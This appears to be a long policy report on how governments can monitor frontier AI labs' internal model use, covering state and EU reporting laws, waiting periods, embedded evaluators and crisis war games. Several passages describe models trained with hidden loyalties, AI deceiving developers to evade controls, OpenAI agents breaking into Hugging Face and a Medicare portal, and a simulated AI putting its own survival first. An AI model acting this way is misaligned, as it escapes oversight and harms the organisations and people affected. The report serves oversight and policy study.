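A lab's leaders can leave even their own board uninformed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT.

Outsiders may also struggle to establish basic facts. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists. The public knows about one unreleased OpenAI model mainly because it played a key part in the break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had deactivated the model without ever naming it publicly.

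Labs do sometimes disclose problems early. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model and was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The model didn't go on sale until September.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China, whose spies face no legal bar on targeting American companies, may at times know more about OpenAI's best work than the US government does. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, spent a year investigating how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals. One former researcher told them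 that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that labs tried to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials.

Their sources are anonymous, and the report dates from April 2025. Both leading labs have since let in more outsiders. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who under his proposal would have access similar to an employee's. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

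These cases show that a lab can keep an important decision quiet for weeks, and perhaps for a few months, but not that it could hide a major project from everyone outside for years. Still, weeks may be enough to settle the outcome before a government acts if research is moving several times faster than usual.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that nobody can seize power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. But an AI that surpassed the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could do much of this work itself, so whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate.

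Davidson and his co-authors then describe three ways this could become dangerous. In the most open one, the head of an institution replaces its staff with AIs loyal only to him or her. Today, a general who gives an illegal order has to find officers who will carry it out. Whether AI officers obeyed would depend on their training, which the general might have chosen.

The loyalty could also be secret. A few people at a lab could train a model to serve its customers normally while waiting for a chance to help the people who trained it. An army or ministry that used the model would then depend on a system secretly loyal to those few people. If the model also did AI research, it might build the same loyalty into its successors, much as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* tries to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

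The last possibility is that senior people in a lab or government have exclusive access to superhuman AI. They could use it for weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and build up their power until they were ready for a coup. Davidson and colleagues separate two versions of this problem. One lab may be far ahead of all the others, or a few people may have access to AI that the rest of their own lab can't use.

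A plot could succeed without all three. A secretly loyal model, for example, might be on sale to everybody.

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a newsletter summary of the paper, Davidson and his colleagues say the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warn that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...*, lists three routes to a coup: taking over the existing armed forces, building AI-controlled forces, or using elected office to dismantle checks and balances.

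All three routes are hard for a lab's leaders without allies in government. To take over the armed forces through AI, they would have to wait for the military to depend on it, and militaries are slow to adopt AI. To build their own forces, they would need factories and large quantities of equipment, which are hard to hide. The last route needs an elected leader. A lab's leader and a head of state working together would be more dangerous than either alone, because they would combine the lab's AI with the state's legal authority and army.

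Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Once it had replaced the soldiers and officials, few humans could control it, and a misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but someone as wrongly confident as OpenBrain's leaders would go ahead.

The argument depends on abilities that no lab has publicly demonstrated. Even Mythos's hacking ability falls far short of what it would take to replace an army or a civil service. Anthropic's August risk report does consider something close to a secret loyalty, "deliberately engineered misalignment", and judges the danger to be low. But the company is assessing its own people, and a senior insider would be well placed to build a hidden goal into a model.

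### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier AI with several groups of stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one provider's model had a secret loyalty, the others might still be trustworthy.

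Auditing is technically the hardest of these, because an auditor has to find a goal that someone has tried to hide. Sharing access stops a few people from monopolising a powerful model, but if the model can break into a hospital's network, each new group with access is another possible source of an attack. Project Glasswing was a compromise between these two risks, although Anthropic chose who took part.

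A lab could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, and such a model might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. But labs also keep helpful-only models, which wouldn't refuse. This training would therefore protect outsiders only if the lab's leaders couldn't secretly use a helpful-only model or train a new one.

### Chains of command

Some security analysts share this concern. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence would concentrate power more than traditional checks and balances can handle. They want a national project to have something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. They also want a plan for eventually getting the benefits to ordinary Americans.

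The nuclear comparison only partly fits. The American system is good at preventing officers from launching a weapon without a valid order, but the President has sole authority to give that order. Copying this system would restrain a lab's staff, and perhaps its chief executive, but not whoever has final authority. The nuclear system also relies on people to carry out each step, whereas an AI system could act on an order without them.

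The Ottawa workshop's recommendation also covers people at the top, whether they are political and military leaders or a chief executive and allies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI-Enabled Coups* and earlier work by Harris and Harris, so their recommendation isn't independent support for the argument. It does show that the idea has reached a government-backed workshop.

### What could stop them?

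States are much more powerful than companies, which is a strong argument that a chief executive acting alone couldn't settle the outcome. A government has courts, police and emergency powers, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. In 2026 the US government used export controls to hold up Fable, and Anthropic couldn't prevent it. But officials have to know what is happening, agree on a response and find the right machines, which may be spread over several cloud companies. They could also be too late if someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

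The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. That ability would help against a model that had escaped its makers' control, but less against company leaders who didn't want to use it. If the head of state were part of the plot, the plotters would have the police and emergency powers on their side.

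Another objection is that rival labs are close behind. A lab with a one-month lead has little that its competitors lack, and their models could help defend against it. This protection weakens if research speeds up, because a one-month lead then represents more progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that a leading developer might use its AI to sabotage its competitors. Competition between labs also doesn't narrow the gap between a lab's leaders and the rest of its staff.

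That leaves the staff, who can leak, resign or refuse. Suppose a secret plan needs n people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that none of them does is 0.98ⁿ.

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses or leaks |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 90% |

The 2% figure is only an illustration, and people don't decide independently. Almost all of OpenAI's staff acted together in 2023, and a leader could choose loyal people for a secret project. But even if the true figures are different, a plan becomes much easier to keep secret as AI replaces the people who would have had to know about it.

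Some of the other checks depend less on staff.

| Check | Why it works now | If AI does most of the lab's work |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Many employees know what the lab is doing | Fewer people know |
| Mass resignation | The company can't operate without its staff | The company can carry on |
| Refusing an order | Someone else has to agree to do the work | Depends on how the lab trained its AI |
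| The board | It can dismiss the chief executive | It keeps its legal power but may have fewer people to tell it what is happening |
| Investors | The lab needs their money for chips | Still works while the lab needs more chips |
| Rival labs | They have similar models | Still works if they remain close |
| Police and courts | They can arrest people and seize property | Still works if they act in time and don't rely on the lab's AI |

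The checks that worked fastest in 2023 weaken the most. A government can't assume that hundreds of employees will talk about the next crisis at a lab and make it public within a day.

### Would government control help?

A government takeover of a lab would solve some of these problems. Officials would no longer have to wait for a company to tell them about a new model, and a chief executive couldn't decide alone whether to use it. The government could impose security clearances and better protection against spies, which Harris and Harris consider urgent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a state with adequate checks and balances would also be more likely than a company to use AI for the general good.

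The condition about checks and balances matters because two of the three most likely kinds of plotter, heads of state and military officials, already work in government. A national project could give them exclusive access they would never have had as customers of a private lab. Secrecy rules might keep out foreign spies but also make it harder for staff to warn Congress or the public. Officials would still have to find out whether a model had a hidden loyalty, since transferring ownership doesn't change its weights.

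Some proposals for nationalisation would merge the labs into one project, so they would no longer be rivals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list such a merger among the things that would leave fewer developers at the frontier. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that a government have several independent suppliers, which a merger would eliminate. A government could instead keep the companies separate and put officials inside each lab, but it would then have to monitor several labs and decide who could overrule their executives in an emergency.

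## What can a government find out about a lab's internal work?

Without taking over a lab, officials can require it to file reports, send people in to test its models, or rely on its leaders and staff to tell them what matters. California has the main law requiring American labs to report regularly on the risks of internal models, and those reports go to state officials. The federal government, which would have to handle a national-security crisis, depends mostly on what the companies choose to share.

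### What the law requires

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is about five times the estimate for GPT-4 in *AI 2027*. Every three months, such a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The duty applies even if the company never releases the model.

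SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A summary of catastrophic risks can therefore leave out how much a model speeds up research and how the lab divides its compute.

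Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress (IFP) report, that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face break-in, since an AI can hack into a company without injuring anyone or doing $1 billion in damage.

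State officials may pass incident reports and employees' complaints on to the federal government. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, and another clause lets only staff with a specific need to know see them. A National Security Council official might have trouble getting a summary.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to remove assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and to cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic earned the equivalent of that new maximum about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

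New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add a second set of reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still showed that date in November. The two states define catastrophic risk in the same way and require identical published safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Kwon and Casper, and the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps a section on registration.

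The European Union's AI Act is harder to apply to an internal model, because its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts one on the market. Kwon and Casper think the duties would usually also apply to a model that staff use in Europe. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. This reading was still untested in January 2026. An American lab might avoid the question by letting only its staff in the United States use the model.

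Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send regulators a detailed report on each model they put on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process, plus reports of any serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
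| Regular information on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | General description of the safety process |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | No fixed interval for a particular internal model |
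| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Does it cover a model never released? | Yes | Yes, if the company develops or operates it in New York | Probably, if staff use it in the EU |

### Which gaps have closed?

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these laws, one of which was unclear scope. Both states require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defined the word, and SB 53 still doesn't. Without a definition, a company could call months of daily use an experiment.

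The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, but an internal model can change every day, and no law has closed this gap. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model may be able to do much more. If each change was too small to matter by the company's own criteria, the company has nothing new to disclose before its next quarterly summary.

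The third gap is that regulators can't ask about a system they don't know exists. New York's register will partly close this gap from January by giving officials a list of developers, but not of the models they use. Neither state can independently check what a company writes in its summaries.

Two bills in Congress would go further, though neither has passed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on internal use and to report incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a company to report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, even if nobody had been harmed.

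The US government has previously had a stronger way to learn about labs' work. According to Fist and colleagues, it used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to privately gather information about frontier AI development. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

### What labs share voluntarily

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US government's AI institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after public release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models before launch. Through these tests, a government can learn about dangerous abilities weeks before the public does. But an agreement that refers to public release may not cover a model that the company keeps for internal use, which is why Britain isn't told about Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

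Fist and colleagues also mention a 30-day early access programme, which gives the US government time to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers can use a new model. Thirty days' notice before a launch is useful for that, but it gives officials much less warning of what the model has already done inside the lab, where staff may have been using it for months, as they did with Mythos Preview.

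Embedded evaluators can see more than regulators or launch testers because they can ask which models staff are using and what has changed since the last report. No statute requires an estimate of the research speed-up, but METR's work at Anthropic produced one. However, Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and a company that invites an evaluator in can also withdraw the invitation.

The White House is trying to spread some of these practices through its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal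 safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors normally answer to the clients that pay them, so officials would need a right to see the findings and some way to respond if a company ignored its auditor.

### How news travelled in 2026

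In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australia's government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 would probably not have helped. A breach with minor effects falls below most of its thresholds, and any report would have gone to California. Some of the three months may also have passed before OpenAI understood what its agent had done. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay, which depends on how well the company monitors its agents.

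OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government directly about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The *New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

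Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed with careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

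This channel worked because the companies recognised that the findings mattered and chose to share them, and because the government had an agency able to understand them. Neither condition is guaranteed for a discovery about AI research. A lab might see a better training method as a trade secret, and CAISI has much less experience and authority than the NSA.

The last case concerns people who carry information out of a lab. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

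The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

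Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help a rival or a spy. But evaluators also learn from informal conversations, and staff who are unsure what they may share may keep quiet even when the company would have let them speak. In this case, the lab may have had good reasons for its limits, and staff may still have withheld more than it required.

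Whistleblower law would give limited protection in such a dispute. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people with the relevant authority inside the company. It doesn't clearly cover reports to METR, which is a private organisation, even when the company has invited METR in as an evaluator. An employee would therefore be safer reporting the same information to a federal agency.

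### Reporting more to Washington

Fist and colleagues want labs to publish much more about their internal work, including how far their internal models are ahead of public ones, how they divide their compute, how often people review the AI's work, and how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments. These figures would cover most of what an official needs to know about the four lab factors.

But they don't want a law requiring companies to publish the figures. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. For the rest, they want employees and industry groups to press for openness. They think the commercial danger is manageable because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already.

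Voluntary publication is weak because a company can decline to publish when the figures are most alarming. A confidential duty to report the same figures to CAISI would protect trade secrets better and wouldn't depend on goodwill. Companies could object that government files leak, and that a central record of every lab's best methods would attract spies. CAISI could reduce that danger by collecting only the size of the speed-up and the division of compute, not the methods behind them.

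CAISI would also need people who could interpret the reports. Fist and colleagues propose 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Some staff would work inside the labs, much as government inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. However, Fist and colleagues would also let CAISI pay labs to do safety work, and an agency that advises and funds the labs might find it harder to report bad news about them.

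One proposal is for the government to use information about a lab's internal work to decide when the lab should slow down. The government would set thresholds in advance for automated research that could cause severe harm. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing applications, or making research safer. Officials could follow this plan only if they knew how the lab divided its compute, which companies could keep to themselves.

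### Making labs wait

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says that even a short wait keeps a lab from immediately using a new model to build its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

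Patel would also require the model to be publicly available during the wait, so no lab could use a model to build its successor until 90 days after its release. Patel would let a company delay a model's release until its safeguards were ready, and let the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. Brinton's simpler rule would let labs use only publicly released models for internal research.

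Mythos Preview shows how much these rules differ. This example assumes that training ended on 24 February, when staff began using the model, and that releasing Fable 5, the safeguarded model of the same class, satisfied the two release rules.

| Rule | Earliest use of Mythos to build better models |
|---|---|
| No wait | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
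| Brinton's public release | 9 June |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 7 September |

Anthropic would probably have released Fable sooner if its own researchers had been waiting for it, so the last two dates are too late as predictions. They still show how strong the incentive to release would be.

The main objection to the waiting period is that it wouldn't slow progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the waiting period with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. If the delay stayed at about twice the length of the wait, adding one year would require a wait of nearly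 six months. These figures depend on a takeoff model whose forecasts have changed often, but the reasoning holds as long as successive AI models are close in ability.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that AI development should stop and that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of ability, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks.

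A waiting period could still help a government that used it to inspect the model. The company would have to tell officials when the period began and give them access. The rule would also need to define clearly what counts as a new model and which research is forbidden. Anthropic's promise covers research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff could still use the new model for security work during the wait. A tool for finding bugs might serve both security work and capabilities research.

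Officials would learn more under Patel's and Brinton's rules, because thousands of outsiders would be using the model before it helped build the next one. One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a company's safeguards can't control a model in public, the company shouldn't trust that model with the more dangerous job of building its successor. This argument is persuasive if the worry is that the model will deceive its makers. It is weaker if the worry is that the model will obey its users too readily, since a vetted researcher is much less likely than a criminal to ask for help making a weapon.

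A release rule could also push a company to launch before its safeguards were ready. Officials would still have to inspect the lab to check which model its researchers were using.

Some critics distrust the waiting period because of who proposed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A fixed wait could favour the leader if it applied equally to a company trying to catch up. However, Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports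 him on both points. If a federal law instead replaced state rules without requiring equivalent reports, officials would lose the summaries California already receives.

### Deterrence needs a view inside

Governments also need to know about labs in other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI could disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if those failed, by attacking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the other to stop it.

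Deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI requires different information from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power doesn't need to know how its rival's weapons research is going in order to threaten retaliation after an attack. A saboteur has to act before the rival's AI becomes powerful enough to prevent the attack, so it needs to know how close the rival is to that point, which machines matter, and afterwards whether the attack worked. The rival must also believe that the saboteur can find these things out, or the threat won't deter it.

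A government can use satellite images and electricity records to find a large data centre, but not to tell whether its chips have moved from serving customers to research, or whether better software has sped up that research. Spies inside the lab might notice these changes, but they would have less time to report them as research accelerated.

Poor information could cause a war as well as a failure to deter one. A state might attack a data centre because it mistook an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on an escalation ladder, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to reduce such mistakes. Fist and colleagues recommend work on verification, including a data centre designed so that outsiders can check its use, and intelligence methods that don't require the other side's cooperation. Amodei mentions a White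 House plan for an incident hotline with China.

A hotline is useful only if the officials who answer it know what their own country's labs are doing. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies may sometimes know more about OpenAI's best work than the US government does, Beijing could decide that an American lab was about to cross a line before anyone in the White House knew the lab was close.

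## What changes when a security exercise includes the lab?

Officials could practise questioning a lab before a real crisis if someone in the exercise played one. A few games already include a lab player, although most of them come from researchers and forecasters rather than defence ministries.

### Games in which players run a lab

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Shahar Avin developed it with a seed grant and a team from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities to help decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It has had five versions, including an online role-play game, a tabletop one and an educational board game. A session usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing states and two playing technology firms.

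*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games over four years, drawing on the experience of the people who ran them. Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable, and company interests were hard to reconcile with national ones. It also found that American firms often hid work from their government, and that no team delayed its final deployment for safety reasons. Robot Insurgency had no company players, so no one in it could have hidden a model from the cabinet.

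The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The project has run it more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page, and players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The project chose this date because it considers the later part of its scenario much less predictable and expects major governments to consider extreme moves only from then on. Even this game therefore begins after the company has spent months using earlier models internally.

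Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people, in which each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI. Other participants played the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was a model that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

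Most runs end with superintelligence, sometimes aligned and sometimes not. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a world war. In some runs, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power.

Other games have lab roles too. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer, describes The Endgame, a game for about 40 players whose roles include OpenAI, Anthropic, venture capital and the Chinese government. In *No Man’s Land*, from the American investment firm Lux Capital, eight players act as leaders in AI companies, politics and defence. RAND already has players act as leaders of companies and civic groups in its Business and Civil Society scenario. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five RAND exercises and concludes that the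 companies developing and deploying AI are closest to where the risks originate. RAND could therefore add a company to one of its cabinet exercises without inventing a new kind of game.

### How much the games can prove

These games are very weak evidence about what will happen. The people who designed Intelligence Rising also ran it and wrote up the results, and they deliberately made AI progress fast. The 43 games show that racing is tempting under those rules, but players who race to deploy a dangerous system face no consequences outside the game, while real executives have more to lose. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of what its alignment tests found, though cancelling one launch is easier than giving up a deployment that would win the race.

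The AI Futures Project sets the pace of AI progress in advance, using the forecast in *AI 2027*, so the number of games that reach superintelligence is not evidence for or against that forecast. Having a human play the AI is also a problem because, as Adler points out after playing that role, a superintelligence would make better plans than his.

Games are more useful for finding out what people overlook and what information they ask for. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND uses them because nobody yet knows which factors matter most or how they are related. RAND is waiting to judge which policies are best until it has run each scenario many more times, even though its first 52 runs took more than 1,400 player hours by Girven's count.

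A game gives stronger evidence if its designers treat it as an experiment. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, recommends controlling the variables, running the game many times and testing a specific hypothesis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did something similar in early 2023. Its report *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years of national-security experience. CSIS staff varied what the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. Similarly, officials might learn that a lab's research had tripled in speed and still make the same recommendations.

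### Two Moonshots with a lab

The following version of Two Moonshots illustrates how to test this. RAND hasn't run it, and most of its numbers are invented. It keeps both of RAND's turns, the first about the Chinese AGI programme and the second about the American company's announcement that it has passed an AGI threshold.

The new version makes all four lab factors playable by adding a lab team of five: the chief executive and the heads of research, safety, security and sales. They play an extra turn set four months before the company's announcement, when staff have just begun using the new model. The company has 100 units of compute, with 60 for research and 40 for customers. The team decides how many customer units to move to research and whether the model may choose experiments or only carry them out. It also debates whether to tell Washington everything now, tell it only about the model's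 hacking ability, or wait.

To compare two versions of the exercise fairly, suppose that in both the lab team moves 20 units to research and waits until the announcement to tell Washington. The officials then get identical briefings, and only the lab team's private fact sheet differs. It gives a research speed-up of 1.2 in the slow version and 3 in the fast one, measured for AI progress as a whole. A speed-up of 3 is at the top of the range METR wouldn't have been surprised to find at Anthropic, and 1.2 is just below the bottom.

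The deadline comes from the power-grid example. On the day of the announcement, at the ordinary pace, the company is 12 months from a model that could disable a power grid, and protecting the grid takes six months. The calculations leave out the small boost from the 20 extra units, which is the same in both versions.

| Hidden fact | Slow version (1.2) | Fast version (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress during four months of internal use, in months at the ordinary pace | 4.8 | 12 |
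| Time from the announcement to the dangerous model | 10 months | 4 months |
| Time left after an 11-week assessment | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Progress over the next year, in months at the ordinary pace | 14.4 | 36 |

### What the officials should recommend

The officials have five main options. If their first aim is to have the grid protected in time, the advice in each version would be roughly this:

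| Option | Slow version | Fast version | Does the advice survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the claim | Yes, before taking costly steps | Yes, but start protecting the grid immediately | Yes, with less time |
| Fund the company | Yes, to build capacity | Only in return for access and limits | Reverses for money without conditions |
| Secure the model | Yes | Yes, urgently | Yes |
| Slow the company | No | Yes, until the grid is protected | Reverses |
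| Approach Beijing | Open a hotline and leave wider talks for later | Open a hotline and start wider talks now | The hotline survives, but the timing of talks changes |

Verification takes a large part of the time available. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, with the company's cooperation. In the slow version, officials could wait for a similar assessment and still have time to protect the grid. In the fast version, waiting would leave them six weeks for that work, which takes six months. Officials would also need to verify the speed-up, because the company might pass a test for AGI in both versions and the result wouldn't show how long they had.

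Officials may have to assess a model without relying on the company that developed it. Shamir and colleagues gave European officials a fictional crisis in which criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on voluntary and possibly biased assessments from its developer. They wanted independent technical experts and regular information from developers.

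Whether officials need to slow the company depends on how much AI speeds up its research. If an order to stop using AI for research returned the company to its ordinary pace, the four months in the fast version would become 12. In the slow version, the same order would turn ten months into 12, but officials don't need the extra two. Protecting the grid takes six months, so they can finish in time without an order if the speed-up is no more than 2 (12 ÷ 6). If they spend 11 weeks verifying first, the limit falls to about 1.4 (12 ÷ 8.5). METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic is at the first limit and above the second, so a real government could easily get this decision wrong.

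The order would probably achieve less than this. If it covered only the newest model, staff would go back to the previous one, which is why the waiting periods Gould and Bostock simulated caused such short delays.

Slowing to the ordinary pace for six months would also give up more progress in the fast version, 12 months compared with about one in the slow version. Players who worried most about falling behind China might therefore resist an order to slow down most strongly when the company was moving fastest. But if China's programme had no comparable help from AI, slowing down would stop the company's lead from growing without erasing it. The argument for slowing down is much weaker if China has stolen the model, because the model could give China's programme that help.

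Securing the model is worthwhile in both versions. In the slow version, a stolen model would save the Chinese programme some of its planned work. In the fast version, it could also greatly speed up the programme's research, provided the programme has enough chips. Better security would take time and inconvenience the company's researchers, but officials can justify it without knowing the size of the speed-up. It would do little to prevent misuse by the company's own leaders.

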